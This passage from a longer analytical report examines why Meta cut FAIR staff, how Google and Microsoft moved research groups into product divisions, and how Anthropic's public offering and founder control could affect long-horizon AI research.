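| Moving money to compute | Slows across the unit | Rises for each remaining researcher | Fall with staff numbers | Those with cheap staff |
| Ending an unproductive programme | Continues elsewhere | Falls only for that programme | Fall only in that field | Those that did not fail |
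| Reassuring investors | Slows visibly | Spending plans shrink | No clear prediction | Those closest to revenue |
| Retreating from long-horizon research | Shifts to people who build the next models | Moves from exploration to the next models | Fall, or face more restrictions | Those closest to a release |

These motives can coexist, and a manager may not know which one mattered most. The predictions are also only tendencies. For instance, a company trying to reassure investors might keep hiring if those investors worried more about weak models than high costs.

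### Whom Meta hired and whom it kept

Meta was hiring for TBD Lab during the cut. It had recently recruited Ananya Kumar from OpenAI and Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines. TBD Lab already had many of the company's highly paid recent hires, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Cutting Roughly 600 AI Jobs as Company Aims to Move Faster* (2025). Wang wrote that the cut "by no means signals any decrease in investment". Recruiting continued into 2026, when Fried reported another prominent hire in *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (2026).

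This is strong evidence against the idea that Meta was moving money from staff to compute. A company with that aim would have stopped making offers that each cost as much as dozens or hundreds of ordinary researchers. Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, expected Meta to quickly invest the salary savings elsewhere. He thought new leaders often make such cuts because they want to do things differently, and he attributed the change more to Wang's arrival than to Meta's finances.

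Meta was due to report its results a week later, which gives some support to the explanation that it cut the jobs to reassure investors. But Wang announced the cut in an internal memo and stressed that spending would continue, which would be unwelcome news to shareholders worried about spending. Meta's planned capital expenditure for 2026 was about twice its 2025 investment.

Llama 4's failure explains part of the October cut, which included product teams. Meta had good reason to reduce the product organisation that built the model, but the failure is a poor reason for cutting FAIR, which had built only the first Llama. LeCun said he had no technical influence on Llama, according to the notes to Unsupervised Learning's *Yann LeCun on Leaving Meta, Breaking The LLM Paradigm* (2026).

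Some FAIR staff were involved in the later models. Tian Yuandong, a FAIR research director who lost his job in the cut, objected when someone online blamed the dismissed teams for Llama 4. He said Meta had discarded him after he had done the dirty work, according to Longport's *Meta layoffs follow-up*. Tian was defending his own record, and Longport is a weak source, but the history of which teams built which Llama models supports his account.

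But Zuckerberg's complaint was broader than Llama 4. Axios reported that he had become concerned months earlier that Meta's existing AI efforts weren't producing the breakthroughs or better performance it needed. FAIR could have failed by that standard even if its science was excellent. LeCun told Heikkilä that his colleagues had plenty of new ideas that Meta's GenAI group should have used, but that it chose what was "essentially safe and proved". If he is right, FAIR looked unproductive to Zuckerberg partly because GenAI ignored its work. LeCun was not a neutral judge of FAIR's ideas, though, and nobody can now test whether they would have made Llama 4 succeed.

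### Fewer conversations

Wang's own explanation was speed. In a smaller team, he wrote, "fewer conversations will be required to make a decision", and each person would have more scope and impact. Some simple arithmetic supports him. A group of *n* people contains this many pairs who might need to talk:

pairs = *n*(*n* − 1) / 2

Cutting a unit from 3,600 people to 3,000 reduces its headcount by 17% and the number of possible pairs of people by 31%, from about 6.5 million to 4.5 million.

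In practice, most of those pairs never speak. Only conversations between people with some say over a model delay it, and a FAIR researcher working on video prediction probably had little say over the next language model, so dismissing that researcher would not save TBD Lab many meetings. Cutting layers of managers or merging duplicate product teams would save far more. Wang's reason therefore fits the product and infrastructure cuts better than the cuts at FAIR.

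Small teams also suit work on a single large model better than exploratory research. Zuckerberg had said that summer that he wanted "the smallest group of people who can fit the whole thing in their head". This makes sense for a large model, because a change to the data can undermine a choice someone else made about the network. Exploratory research has no single system for everyone to understand, and its value comes partly from people trying approaches that don't fit together.

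The Pragmatic Engineer's *Meta wanted to reduce teams by 60% because of AI* raises another problem with very small teams. Innovation often comes from people who have time for work that isn't urgent, and a team of five or fewer has almost no such time. The argument is about engineering teams, but a researcher with an untested idea needs that time even more than an engineer does.

### The competition for chips

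A source inside Meta told CNBC that Wang considered the AI unit bloated, with FAIR and the product teams competing for compute. Tian said in an interview, reported in The Star's *Meta Platforms' AI lay-offs triggered by resource competition, says ex-researcher* (2025), that limited compute had caused internal conflicts as language models became the industry's main focus. Their accounts of the shortage are more believable because they agree even though the two men had opposite interests in the cut.

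Given the shortage, Meta could have gained more from the chips its dismissed researchers had been using than from their salaries. At $2 per chip-hour, $300 million of saved payroll would rent about 17,000 chips for a year. Meta Superintelligence Labs was using the equivalent of about a million H100s at the end of 2025, so the money would have added only 1.7% to its compute. If the 600 dismissed employees, a sixth of the staff, had been using more than 1.7% of the unit's compute, their departure freed more chips than their salaries could have rented.

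That threshold seems low enough for Meta to have crossed it, though exploratory researchers can work with far fewer chips than a team training a large model. Meta has not published how much compute FAIR received before or after the cut. If each remaining FAIR researcher had more chips in 2026 than in 2025, the cut would look more like an attempt to focus on a few exploratory projects than a decision to do less exploratory research.

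### A new check on publishing

A few weeks before the cut, Meta began requiring additional review of FAIR's research before publication. The Information's *A Meta Change on Publishing Research Causes a Stir in Its AI Group* reports that members of FAIR saw this as a new restriction on their freedom. Meta had spent much of 2025 pushing the group to contribute to products and spend less time sharing research, which can help competitors. LeCun was so unhappy that in September he wondered aloud to colleagues whether he should quit as FAIR's chief scientist.

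An extra review is hard to reconcile with wanting faster decisions, at least in FAIR. It also came before the job losses, so the smaller staff didn't cause it. It is easier to explain as a response to rivalry. In the older industries that Arora, Belenzon and Sheer studied, companies published less when rivals used their science, and FAIR had been publishing its work for anyone to use since 2013.

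Meta remained open about some of its work. *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) described the company's new Muse models as open source in September 2026. But a company can release a finished model to attract developers or push down a rival's prices while still limiting what its scientists write about ideas that no product uses yet.

### Why LeCun left

In November 2025, LeCun announced that he would leave Meta at the end of the year, after five years as FAIR's founding director and seven as the company's chief AI scientist (The Decoder's *Yann LeCun leaves Meta to launch new AI startup*). Earlier that year, when some insiders said FAIR was "dying a slow death", he had called the changes "a new beginning" for long-term research.

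LeCun left mainly for scientific reasons. He works on world models, which learn from video and other data how the physical world behaves, so they can predict the results of an action. He considers language models useful but a "dead end" for reaching superintelligence. He told Heikkilä that the people Meta had hired for its new laboratory were "completely LLM-pilled" and that staying had become politically difficult.

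LeCun objected to working in an organisation that had committed itself to a method he thought would fail. Jerry Tworek's dispute with OpenAI was over compute, but LeCun did not say that Meta had refused him chips. He said that Wang never told him what to do and that Zuckerberg liked his world-model research. Meta's commitment to language models came from a race in which every serious rival was building them, but the recruits may also have believed that the method was best. The theorems that OpenAI's language models proved in 2026 made that belief look more reasonable, although proving theorems does not test how well a model understands the physical world.

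LeCun also left because his research was turning out to have possible uses in jet engines and heavy industry, which did not interest Meta. This reason had little to do with rivals. Meta earns nearly all its money from advertising and lacks the broad technological base that Nelson thought would help a firm use its discoveries, so it could have kept little of the value of a better jet engine even without competitors in AI. LeCun took the work to a start-up, with Meta as a partner.

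### Larger cuts in 2026

In May 2026, Meta cut about 8,000 jobs, or 10% of its workforce, and moved another 7,000 people into changed roles as part of its shift towards AI, according to NPR's *Meta slashes 8,000 jobs as it pivots towards AI* (2026). At $500,000 per employee, which is probably more than the average employee cost, this would save $4 billion a year, about 3% of the roughly $140 billion Meta planned to spend on long-lived assets in 2026. Even so, saving money is a more believable motive here than it was in October. Umar Ruhi, a professor of digital transformation at the University of Ottawa, saw both real restructuring around AI and cuts better explained by changes of strategy and cost. The May cut covered the whole company, so it is poor evidence of what Meta wanted from its researchers.

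In June, Meta appointed Dawn Song, a computer scientist, as vice-president of AI research. She described the next frontier as AI agents that are "economically valuable" (Hale (2026), in *New Meta AI research chief says the next frontier is AI agents*). A researcher could spend years on such agents, but the goal is much closer to a product than the one LeCun set for FAIR in 2013. Song's remarks may not have guided Meta for long. By October the company had parted ways with her start-up, Virtue AI, because the arrangement "didn't work out as planned" (Gold (2026), in *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI*).

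The release schedule also mattered to employees who kept their jobs. Albergotti reported that Tulloch had been delaying his departure from Meta until the Muse models and assistant launched successfully.

### Which explanations fit best

A retreat from long-horizon research best explains the job cuts at FAIR. Meta protected the group building its next models, recruited for it, directed FAIR's ideas towards that group's training runs and put new limits on publishing. Most of this happened before anyone lost a job. No other explanation predicts all of it. The product and infrastructure teams were not doing long-horizon research, so their job losses need another explanation. Wang's wish for speed and Zuckerberg's anger about Llama 4 are both convincing.

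Meta could reasonably object to the word "retreat". Its stated goal is superintelligence, which has no agreed definition or delivery date, and it has greatly increased its spending in pursuit of it. In that broad sense, Meta's long-horizon research grew, as OpenAI's did by Mark Chen's account, but Meta's research outside the language-model programme shrank.

Meta could afford both long-horizon research and work on its next model. It had funded FAIR from advertising profits for nearly twelve years, much as AT&T funded Bell Labs, and it was still making those profits in October 2025. But it lacked a competitive model and enough chips for everyone who wanted them. A rich company can keep a laboratory open through years without a useful result, but Meta's leaders no longer wanted to once they thought they were losing the race for the next model.

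## Moving research groups into product divisions at Google and Microsoft

In 2026, Google and Microsoft changed whom some of their researchers reported to. This kind of change can redirect a group's work without appearing in any budget, so it is harder for outsiders to measure than Meta's job cuts at FAIR, which could be counted.

### What a new boss can change

Suppose a company moves 50 researchers from its research laboratory into the division that builds its main model. The researchers keep their salaries and their chips, but their new manager has a release due in three months and will ask for whatever might improve it. If they want more compute for an untested idea, they have to ask the person who also has to find compute for the next training run. A good paper or a promising prototype counted as a successful year in the laboratory, but the division's managers mainly care whether the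 next model scores higher.

The researchers gain something too. Product teams often ignore what a separate laboratory produces, while a group inside the division works alongside the people who decide what goes into the model. Whether the company ends up using more long-horizon research depends on three numbers:

expected results in use = projects funded × chance that each works × chance that a product uses it

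The figures below are invented.

| | Separate laboratory | Product division that still explores | Product division focused on the next release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-horizon projects funded | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| Chance that a project works | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Chance that a product uses a working result | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| Expected results in use | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.16 |

The division could fund half as many long-horizon projects as the laboratory did and still put twice as many results into products. With five projects, it would put as many results into products as the laboratory did. With fewer than five, its better access to users would no longer make up for the lost research.

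This calculation includes only results that the company uses. A discovery that mainly helped biologists, as AlphaFold did, would add nothing to it, and a division responsible for its own revenue may well give such a discovery no value either.

### DeepMind inside Google

Google paid £400 million for DeepMind in 2014, according to 赵 in *研究老臣离任、整合DeepMind！谷歌AI战略巨变，专注大模型业务*. DeepMind had its own mission and culture, and Google has reduced the lab's independence in stages.

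| Date | Change | Effect on who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Google buys DeepMind | The laboratory stays in London under its co-founder Demis Hassabis |
| 2021 | DeepMind's drug-discovery work becomes a separate Alphabet company, Isomorphic Labs | Drug discovery no longer competes with DeepMind's other projects |
| 2023 | Google merges DeepMind with Google Brain, its AI laboratory in California | Hassabis runs both, but they have to build Gemini |
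| 2025 | Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, makes Koray Kavukcuoglu chief AI architect | Hassabis's deputy becomes responsible for putting Gemini into Google's products |
| August 2026 | Kavukcuoglu takes over DeepMind's daily operations | The person in charge of Gemini also decides what else DeepMind does |

The 2023 merger of Google Brain and DeepMind gave Hassabis more researchers but less freedom. Fortune (2025) listed it among the risks Google took on the way to its recovery in late 2025. According to *谷歌AI人事动荡* (肖, 2026), Hassabis said in early 2026 that DeepMind had needed a year to 18 months to learn to work as Google's "engine room", building models for the rest of the company to use. But the two laboratories' researchers stayed on separate continents, which complicated decisions and frustrated people in both places, according to The Straits Times.

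DeepMind's independence also had a commercial cost. In *Exclusive-Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle*, Cai (2026) reported for Reuters that DeepMind had pursued a wider range of research than its rivals. An earlier Reuters investigation had found that Hassabis worked against some projects that could have earned Alphabet money or helped it in the AI race. His allies at Google denied that he neglected the business or cared too much about long-term science.

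Google's existing business could also discourage it from releasing a product. *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking* (Kan, Brookhart and colleagues, 2026), an article by the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that DeepMind had a chatbot a year before ChatGPT appeared, but Google would not release it for fear of disrupting its core business. This is the replacement effect Arrow described. Moving researchers closer to a profitable product does not guarantee that their results will reach users if those results threaten the product.

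### The August 2026 overhaul

Google caught up with its rivals when it released Gemini 3 in November 2025, then fell behind again. In April 2026 its co-founder Sergey Brin, who no longer holds an executive title, told hundreds of employees that DeepMind had to move faster. Cai reports that he also urged key staff to commit fully to Gemini and pushed for more resources for recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human help. Despite his urgency, Brin was still willing to fund research with a very uncertain outcome if it might decide the competition.

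In May, Pichai said that the next major model would come in June, but it never came out (Mills, 2026, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*). Internal tests showed that the new flagship still trailed its rivals in areas such as coding, and by August it was two months late. The forecasting company FutureSearch thought Google had scrapped the base model and built it again. Reuters also learned of structural problems, which *裁员三分之一！谷歌投降了？* (城北徐公, 2026) summarises as too little compute, disagreements among Gemini's several leaders and too many layers of management.

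Google announced the overhaul on 5 August in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, a post by Pichai and Hassabis (2026). Hassabis became chair of DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. Kavukcuoglu took over as a senior vice-president reporting to Pichai, responsible for Gemini, frontier research, the Gemini app and Google's AI tools for developers, according to The Business Engineer. A Google spokesperson told Reuters that he would have the final say on DeepMind's major decisions (智东西, *谷歌大调整内幕*, 2026). Kavukcuoglu can therefore move staff from an exploratory project to the app without negotiating with anyone who represents only research.

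Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left at the same time with three senior colleagues to start a company that automates machine-learning research. Dean and one of the three, Oriol Vinyals, had led Gemini with Kavukcuoglu. Alphabet's shares fell 4% that day. Investors learned of the new structure, the departures and the delayed model's troubles in quick succession, so the fall is poor evidence of what they thought about any one of these events.

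At a meeting the next day, Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu told staff that daily work in the laboratory would stay the same and that several nontechnical teams would move from DeepMind into Google's corporate structure. Cai writes that the meeting left staff in little doubt that the organisation, which had once encouraged side projects, now gave priority to regaining the lead.

Hassabis said the change would let him concentrate on long-term strategy and scientific breakthroughs, including his work at Isomorphic Labs, which he still runs (AFP's *Google-parent Alphabet shakes up AI division* (2026)). His biographer, Sebastian Mallaby, thought the announcement only confirmed that Kavukcuoglu had already been running DeepMind's research for some time. Five of Reuters's sources said Kavukcuoglu had overseen Gemini's development for more than a year. Hassabis remained the best-known advocate for long-term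 science at DeepMind, but he no longer managed the people and chips it would need.

Pichai wrote that DeepMind would focus closely on areas that still needed improvement. 肖 takes this to mean that scarce researchers and compute would go to Gemini's most urgent weaknesses and Google's most important products. Counterpoint Research's *Google’s AI Strategy is in its own ‘Discovery Loop’* (2026) went further, calling DeepMind a research laboratory that Google had turned into a profit centre. Both interpretations come from outsiders, and nobody has published a list of projects that DeepMind closed.

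### Had Google left the race?

Two days after the announcement, Kan and colleagues wrote that DeepMind was no longer a frontier laboratory and now had no chance of ever building the best model again. They thought Google Cloud, which rents computing power to other companies, had won a long fight with DeepMind over chips.

SemiAnalysis based this argument mainly on how Google was allocating its chips. It estimated that Google was selling Anthropic more than a fifth of all the TPUs (Google's own AI chips) that it would ship between July 2026 and the end of 2027, on top of the hundreds of thousands that Anthropic already rented. Meta and SpaceX also rent chips to rivals, but on terms that let them take the capacity back for their own researchers. According to SemiAnalysis, Google's long contracts with Anthropic gave DeepMind no prospect of getting capacity back this way.

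Google had a strong financial reason to sell computing capacity and chips to other companies. SemiAnalysis put Gemini's annualised revenue at $12 billion in the second quarter of 2026. It expected Google Cloud to be earning over $73 billion a year from other companies' AI work by the end of 2027, plus $120 billion from selling TPUs. The comparison is skewed in favour of selling, because it sets Gemini's 2026 revenue against forecasts for a year and a half later and omits whatever Gemini does to keep people using Google's search engine. Still, a manager allocating chips could be choosing between a customer with a signed contract and a Gemini model that was late.

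The seven people who spoke to Reuters tied both the reorganisation and Google's commercial strategy to its effort to regain the lead in AI models. Senior managers in Google Cloud expected Kavukcuoglu's appointment to ease their disputes with DeepMind over TPUs, but that is compatible with either account, because a single decision-maker could settle a dispute by giving Cloud the chips or by deciding quickly what Gemini needed.

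Both accounts come from people with reasons to be biased. SemiAnalysis had told paying clients in July that Gemini would only get worse, and the overhaul seemed to confirm that forecast. Reuters's sources knew Gemini's development well, and insiders may prefer to describe a painful change as a plan to win.

The race may also have stopped mattering much to Google. In *Google doesn't need the LLM crown*, Albergotti (2026) thought the company might never lead again and would probably be fine, because competition had shifted to using AI for real tasks. On this view, Google could sell chips to the leaders and put adequate models into products people already used.

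### What Gemini 4 settled

On 30 September, less than two months after the overhaul, Google released Gemini 4 Argon to a small group of cybersecurity partners. It scored 53 on a broad index of AI capability, the same as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 23 points above Google's previous model of that class (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). Four weeks later, Google released Gemini 4 Carbon, which ranked first on a new version of the index (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026).

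FutureSearch had expected Gemini 4 to reach the public in June 2027 but recorded it as available on 13 October 2026. Gemini 4 Carbon came second in tests of coding agents, three points behind Claude Opus 5.5, even though weakness in coding had delayed the earlier flagship.

However, Bloomberg reported that some Google employees had found Argon's performance lacking in internal tests. Google said the report was inaccurate. *Google stands by Gemini 4 performance as some claim it 'struggles'* (Schoon, 2026) described the same gap between high scores and reported trouble in real use. When Carbon took first place, only selected users could try it, and it did not lead in every area. A rival can also take first place on an index within weeks.

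SemiAnalysis correctly predicted that Google Cloud's growth would accelerate. Growth rose from 82% in the second quarter to 103% in the third. But SemiAnalysis was wrong to infer from Google's large sales to rivals that Google had given up competing with them. Google had enough chips both to supply its competitors and to train a leading model, at least for one generation.

Gemini 4 supports Reuters's account of what Google wanted, but it is a weak test of the new structure. Pichai told investors in July that training for Gemini 4 had already begun and that it was one of the company's most ambitious training runs. Kavukcuoglu was already overseeing Gemini when Google released the successful Gemini 3 and when it abandoned the flagship due in June. His formal promotion came too late to affect either outcome, and probably too late to affect most of Gemini 4.

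Regaining the lead also doesn't show what happened to long-horizon research. SemiAnalysis expected DeepMind's chips to go to cloud customers, while Reuters's sources described an effort to concentrate on Gemini. Either change could leave fewer resources for robotics or a new problem in biology. There is good evidence that DeepMind's priorities narrowed, but still little that particular projects lost staff or compute.

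### An unconfirmed report of mass layoffs

On 14 August the Chinese technology site 爱范儿 reported that DeepMind would stop developing frontier models, concentrate on its cheaper Flash models, and might cut a third or more of its staff (*谷歌不再追逐前沿，DeepMind 或大幅裁员* (2026)). It said DeepMind had 7,000 to 8,000 employees, so a third would be roughly 2,300 to 2,700 jobs. Its source said Google had not decided whether or when to make the cuts. Google did not reply to the site's questions, and the report of layoffs remains unconfirmed.

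The other half of the story now looks wrong, since Google released two frontier models within eleven weeks. That is a reason to doubt the source, but the layoff report could still be true, because Google could have kept building such models with fewer people. 城北徐公, a commentator who had not seen the original source, called the layoff report a garbled version of a plan to remove 35% of managers with very small teams, mostly in businesses such as Google Cloud. That explanation is also unconfirmed.

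爱范儿 also reported that DeepMind had met only about half of its internal goals in its latest annual review and was too weak a performer to win more resources. If this is true, a laboratory that misses its product targets can get fewer chips, which makes the next target harder to reach and leaves fewer for work that does not count towards it.

The same article makes a reasonable case for cheaper models. Search, Gmail and YouTube serve billions of people, so they need a model that is capable enough, fast and almost free to run. If the needs of those products determined DeepMind's goals, its researchers might work on efficiency for years and never need to build the most capable model possible.

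### The end of AI Frontiers

Microsoft's reorganisation was much smaller. John Langford, one of the people it affected, describes it in detail in *The End of AI Frontiers* (2026). He helped to found AI Frontiers in 2023 as a group within Microsoft Research, the company's long-standing laboratory. He explains that a researcher working alone could no longer keep up after ChatGPT, because even a clever idea would arrive late and one person could not build a conventional model strong enough to compare it with.

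AI Frontiers grew to about 50 people. Much of its work was on agents, including AutoGen, a framework for coordinating them, and Fara, a model that operates a computer. Langford and several colleagues in New York worked on more basic questions. They developed a training objective called Next Latent to help models extrapolate, an improved version of the Muon training algorithm, and a network called the Full Bandwidth Transformer, which uses recursion to get more capability from a model. Compute was often very scarce.

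In early September 2026, Microsoft moved the group into Microsoft AI, the much larger division that builds the company's own models. Langford saw a case for the move because each side was ahead in some areas. But he found that Microsoft AI's leaders, who had come from the start-up Inflection AI, believed in scaling and "aggressively not research". They put most of their effort into collecting and improving training data, which was far from his group's work. He also saw signs that the division did not want the group.

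Langford acknowledges that the leaders had reasons for their approach, since larger models do make better predictions and a business can forecast the returns to scale much more easily than the returns to research. He objects that they adopted one good idea and dropped the other. He found new positions for his staff as best he could and left, and by his account the group's other founding leaders seem to have reached a similar conclusion.

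His main evidence that research is worth its cost is a set of experiments at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. They suggest that a variant of the Full Bandwidth Transformer might perform as well as an ordinary model twice its size. If that held for Microsoft's largest models, training and inference would cost much less. A saving that large would justify the research even at a modest chance of success, but the experiments have not shown that the result holds at full scale.

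The ByteDance result also shows why a division might leave this kind of research to others. Microsoft's researchers published their network, and ByteDance was testing something similar within months. If such ideas circulate freely, Microsoft AI can wait until someone else has shown which ones work. To do that well, it would need people who could recognise a good idea early, and it had just lost several of them.

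### Microsoft's side

Langford is a party to the dispute and has spent his career on the research he says Microsoft undervalued. Microsoft Research said AI Frontiers would continue its work under the new structure, according to EconoTimes' *John Langford Says Microsoft AI Reorganization Clashed With His Research Priorities* (2026). Both accounts could be accurate, since a team may continue its projects while the people training the main model take no interest in them, which is roughly what Langford describes.

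Langford's claim that Microsoft AI was against research is probably too strong. The division does research when it tests new designs on its ladder of models, though nearly all of it is short-term work for the next model. He may have meant only that it was against more speculative research.

He also judged the division quickly, publishing his account about two months after the transfer. Few new designs could go from a small experiment to a released model in that time. But he complains that he could not get his group's ideas "even seriously considered", and two months is long enough for a manager to consider an idea.

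Microsoft had a strategic reason to concentrate its researchers. Days before the transfer, Ali Farhadi, who leads its Superintelligence team, described a long-term mission of self-sufficiency in AI, including building frontier models and tuning them for particular industries (Foley, 2026, in *Microsoft 2.5*). The company had loosened its partnership with OpenAI in April and its own models were still behind the frontier, so it may have seen having several groups pursue separate ideas as nonessential.

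A month after the transfer, Stiffler (2026) reported the departure of Peter Lee, a former head of Microsoft Research, in *Microsoft executives Peter Lee, president of Microsoft Science, and EVP Ryan Roslansky*. Nothing public links the departure to the transfer.

### The case for integration

Langford objected to how Microsoft AI treated research, not to research groups working with product teams, and his own history supplies some of the best arguments for bringing the two together. He founded AI Frontiers because isolated researchers could not test their ideas convincingly. After leaving Microsoft AI, he considered returning to Microsoft Research but did not want to work where his research had "no path to real use". He had failed to get his ideas adopted from inside the division and thought he had even less chance from outside it.

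Google's history shows how a company can lose out by keeping its research laboratory separate. Its researchers invented the Transformer, but OpenAI built the most successful early product with it. By August 2026, Gemini's app had passed a billion monthly users, 600 million of whom had arrived since May 2025, according to figures from Pichai reported by 爱范儿. A DeepMind researcher whose improvement goes into Gemini can therefore reach more people within weeks than most scientists reach in a career.

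Integration can also end duplicated work. Langford knew of at least four separate efforts at Microsoft to build the software that turns data into a trained model. Building it takes a great deal of labour before anyone can test an idea. AI Frontiers had shared its version with the rest of Microsoft Research, but the other three teams had not shared theirs. One good system would have freed people for both long-horizon and short-term research.

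Scarce compute makes the argument stronger. In the earlier example of a team comparing two training methods, having only a quarter of the necessary runs reduced the team's chance of detecting a real improvement from 80% to 29%. If four groups each tested the same idea with a quarter of the runs, the company would use the same total compute but get less reliable results. The chance that at least one group detected a real improvement would be 75%. If the idea were worthless, the chance that at least one group reported a false effect would be 19%, compared with 5% for a single team with all the runs.

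Moving exploratory researchers into a product division can protect them from cuts. When revenue falls short, researchers in a separate laboratory are an obvious group to cut, but those who have contributed to the main model have allies in the division that earns the money.

### What the company can lose

These benefits depend on what the division does with the researchers. Langford describes a group that gave up its protected place in the laboratory without gaining a way to get its research into the product. In the earlier table, such a group would have the two projects from the last column but the 20% chance of adoption from the first column. Its expected number of results in use would be 0.04, a tenth of the laboratory's.

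Everyone in a single division can also share the same mistaken belief. In March's simulation, an organisation learned more when some members were slow to adopt its shared beliefs. A separate laboratory provides such people almost by accident, because its managers report to someone outside the product division. Microsoft AI has lost little if it is right about scaling, but the people most likely to notice if it is wrong have left or now work for managers who disagree with them.

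Moving a group can also harm the work of researchers who weren't moved. Langford thought Microsoft Research had broken its basic deal with its staff, that good work would lead to good things, because AI Frontiers had done good work and lost its independence without its consent. A researcher elsewhere in the laboratory with a five-year project might switch to a shorter one, even though their own budget and manager haven't changed.

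Departures are another drawback of integration, but integration does not explain all of them. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) describes how people were also leaving DeepMind for very large salaries and shares elsewhere. Google's weak position in coding gave them another reason to leave, regardless of the reporting structure.

A company could try to keep the benefits without these drawbacks by leaving a laboratory's goals and compute under a separate manager while requiring the product division to test the laboratory's best results at full scale. The division would lose some control over its chips, which is probably why executives who believe their company is behind rarely choose this arrangement.

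### What each company was impatient with

Neither company made these changes to save money. If the 50 members of AI Frontiers had each been paid $1 million a year, their combined pay would have equalled about two and a half hours of Microsoft's planned capital spending for 2026. Microsoft also moved them to another division instead of dismissing them. Google's changes fit well with one explanation considered for Meta's cuts, that they were meant to speed up decisions. Google had a late model, several leaders on two continents and a dispute over chips, and it gave one person authority over most of these problems.

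Rivalry was part of Google's motive. Brin told staff that they had to catch up, and Reuters's sources connected the new structure with that goal. The evidence that rivalry motivated Microsoft is indirect. The company wanted to depend less on OpenAI, which gave it a reason to prefer methods with predictable results. But Langford describes his managers' preference for scaling as a conviction, which they might have held even with little competition.

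The two companies also turned away from different kinds of long-horizon research. At DeepMind, research far from Google's main products came under the most pressure, while Brin was asking for more highly uncertain research that might help Gemini. At Microsoft, Langford's group was working on cheaper and more capable language models, which Microsoft AI sells and markets largely on price. His research was closely tied to the product, but nobody could say whether it would work.

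## Shareholders, founder control and new companies for long-horizon research

Microsoft's managers could move John Langford's group without its consent because they controlled its budget and staff. But managers answer to a board of directors, and whoever elects the board can influence how long a company waits for results. At most listed companies, shareholders elect the board, and they may want profits sooner than a research group can deliver. When Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, its founders arranged to keep most of the votes.

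### How going public changed research at older companies

Going public gives a company money it could spend on research, but also shareholders who judge it every trading day. A simple comparison of listed and private companies cannot show which effect is stronger, because companies often go public just after a breakthrough, and their next inventions would probably look less impressive even if they had stayed private.

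Bernstein (2015), in *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, compared companies that went public with companies that applied to do so and then withdrew. Weaker companies may be more likely to withdraw, so he used the Nasdaq's movements in the two months after each application to isolate the effect of going public. A falling market makes some companies withdraw offerings they would otherwise have completed, but it should have little direct effect on what their inventors do over the next five years.

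Bernstein (2011), an earlier draft of the same paper, explains the method with three equally common kinds of company. The invented scores below measure the quality of a company's later research, and going public lowers them by 0.8.

| Prospects of the company | If the market rises | If the market falls |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Goes public, 2.2 | Goes public, 2.2 |
| Middling | Goes public, 1.2 | Stays private, 2.0 |
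| Weak | Stays private, 1.0 | Stays private, 1.0 |
| Average score | 1.467 | 1.733 |
| Share that go public | ⅔ | ⅓ |

The companies that go public score 1.87 on average and the private ones 1.33, so a simple comparison would suggest that going public improves research. Comparing the two columns gives the right answer:

effect = (1.467 − 1.733) ÷ (⅔ − ⅓) = −0.8

Bernstein studied companies that applied to go public between 1985 and 2003. In the draft's sample, 1,488 went public and 323 withdrew. He judged a patent's quality by how often later patents cited it, compared with other patents from the same year and field. Going public lowered that quality by about 40% and left the number of patents unchanged. As a check, he tested whether Nasdaq movements after companies had made their choice predicted the quality of their later patents. They did not, which suggests that the market affected patent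 quality only through the decision to go public.

Andrews (2013), summarising the research for Stanford's business school, reports that inventors at companies that went public were about 18% more likely to leave, and that the quality of patents by those who stayed fell by 48%. The companies hired new inventors and bought other firms. Purchased patents made up almost a third of their portfolios over the next five years and were better than the patents their own staff produced.

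In *IPOs and Innovation* (2012), Bernstein suspects that managers who fear for their jobs choose projects that are easy to explain to investors. The decline was smaller, and fewer inventors left, when the chief executive also chaired the board and was therefore harder to dismiss. But he could not rule out another explanation, that inventors who have just become rich have less reason to attempt something difficult. He adds that the departures may be good for society, because inventors can start new ventures.

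*Going Public* (2015), a study in the *Journal of Marketing Research*, differs from Bernstein on the number of innovations. According to *Want your company to remain innovative?* (2015), it found that newly listed companies introduced more innovations and more varieties of each. A new variety doesn't always need a new patent, so the two studies could both be right. Both found that the innovations became more conservative, which matters more for long-horizon research than their number.

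The 40% figure is a poor forecast for Anthropic. It comes from companies whose decision to go public depended on the market, like the middling ones in the table. Anthropic looks more like one of the strong companies, because it went ahead at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion after an earlier expectation of $2 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). It also had demanding investors and very large contracts before it went public, so the offering may have changed less for its managers than one would have for those of a small software company in 1995.

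### What the offering paid for

Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that it had sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for about $93.5 billion. A simultaneous private sale raised the total to $119.5 billion. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reported that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion after fees.

That would cover about 20 months of payments to suppliers, at the rate Anthropic had committed to for the year after September. The $200 million search for a new method in the earlier example would use less than 0.2% of the money. But Anthropic already had plenty of cash before the offering. By Mowshowitz's count, it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. If Anthropic turns down a long-horizon project in 2027, it will probably do so because it wants the chips or the staff for something else.

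Some of Anthropic's new shareholders are also its suppliers. Google bought about $10 billion of shares, but the further financing Anthropic could request from it fell from $20 billion to $10 billion, so Anthropic mostly got the money sooner. Broadcom, which supplies computing equipment and offers loans to help Anthropic pay for it, bought about $1 billion. Both companies earn more when Anthropic uses more compute, so they have a reason that ordinary shareholders lack to prefer larger models to a method that would need fewer chips.

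### What the founders' votes can protect

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, shares control of the company with his sister Daniela, who chairs its board, and five other founders. By Bernstein's measure, he would still count as fairly easy to dismiss because he isn't the chair.

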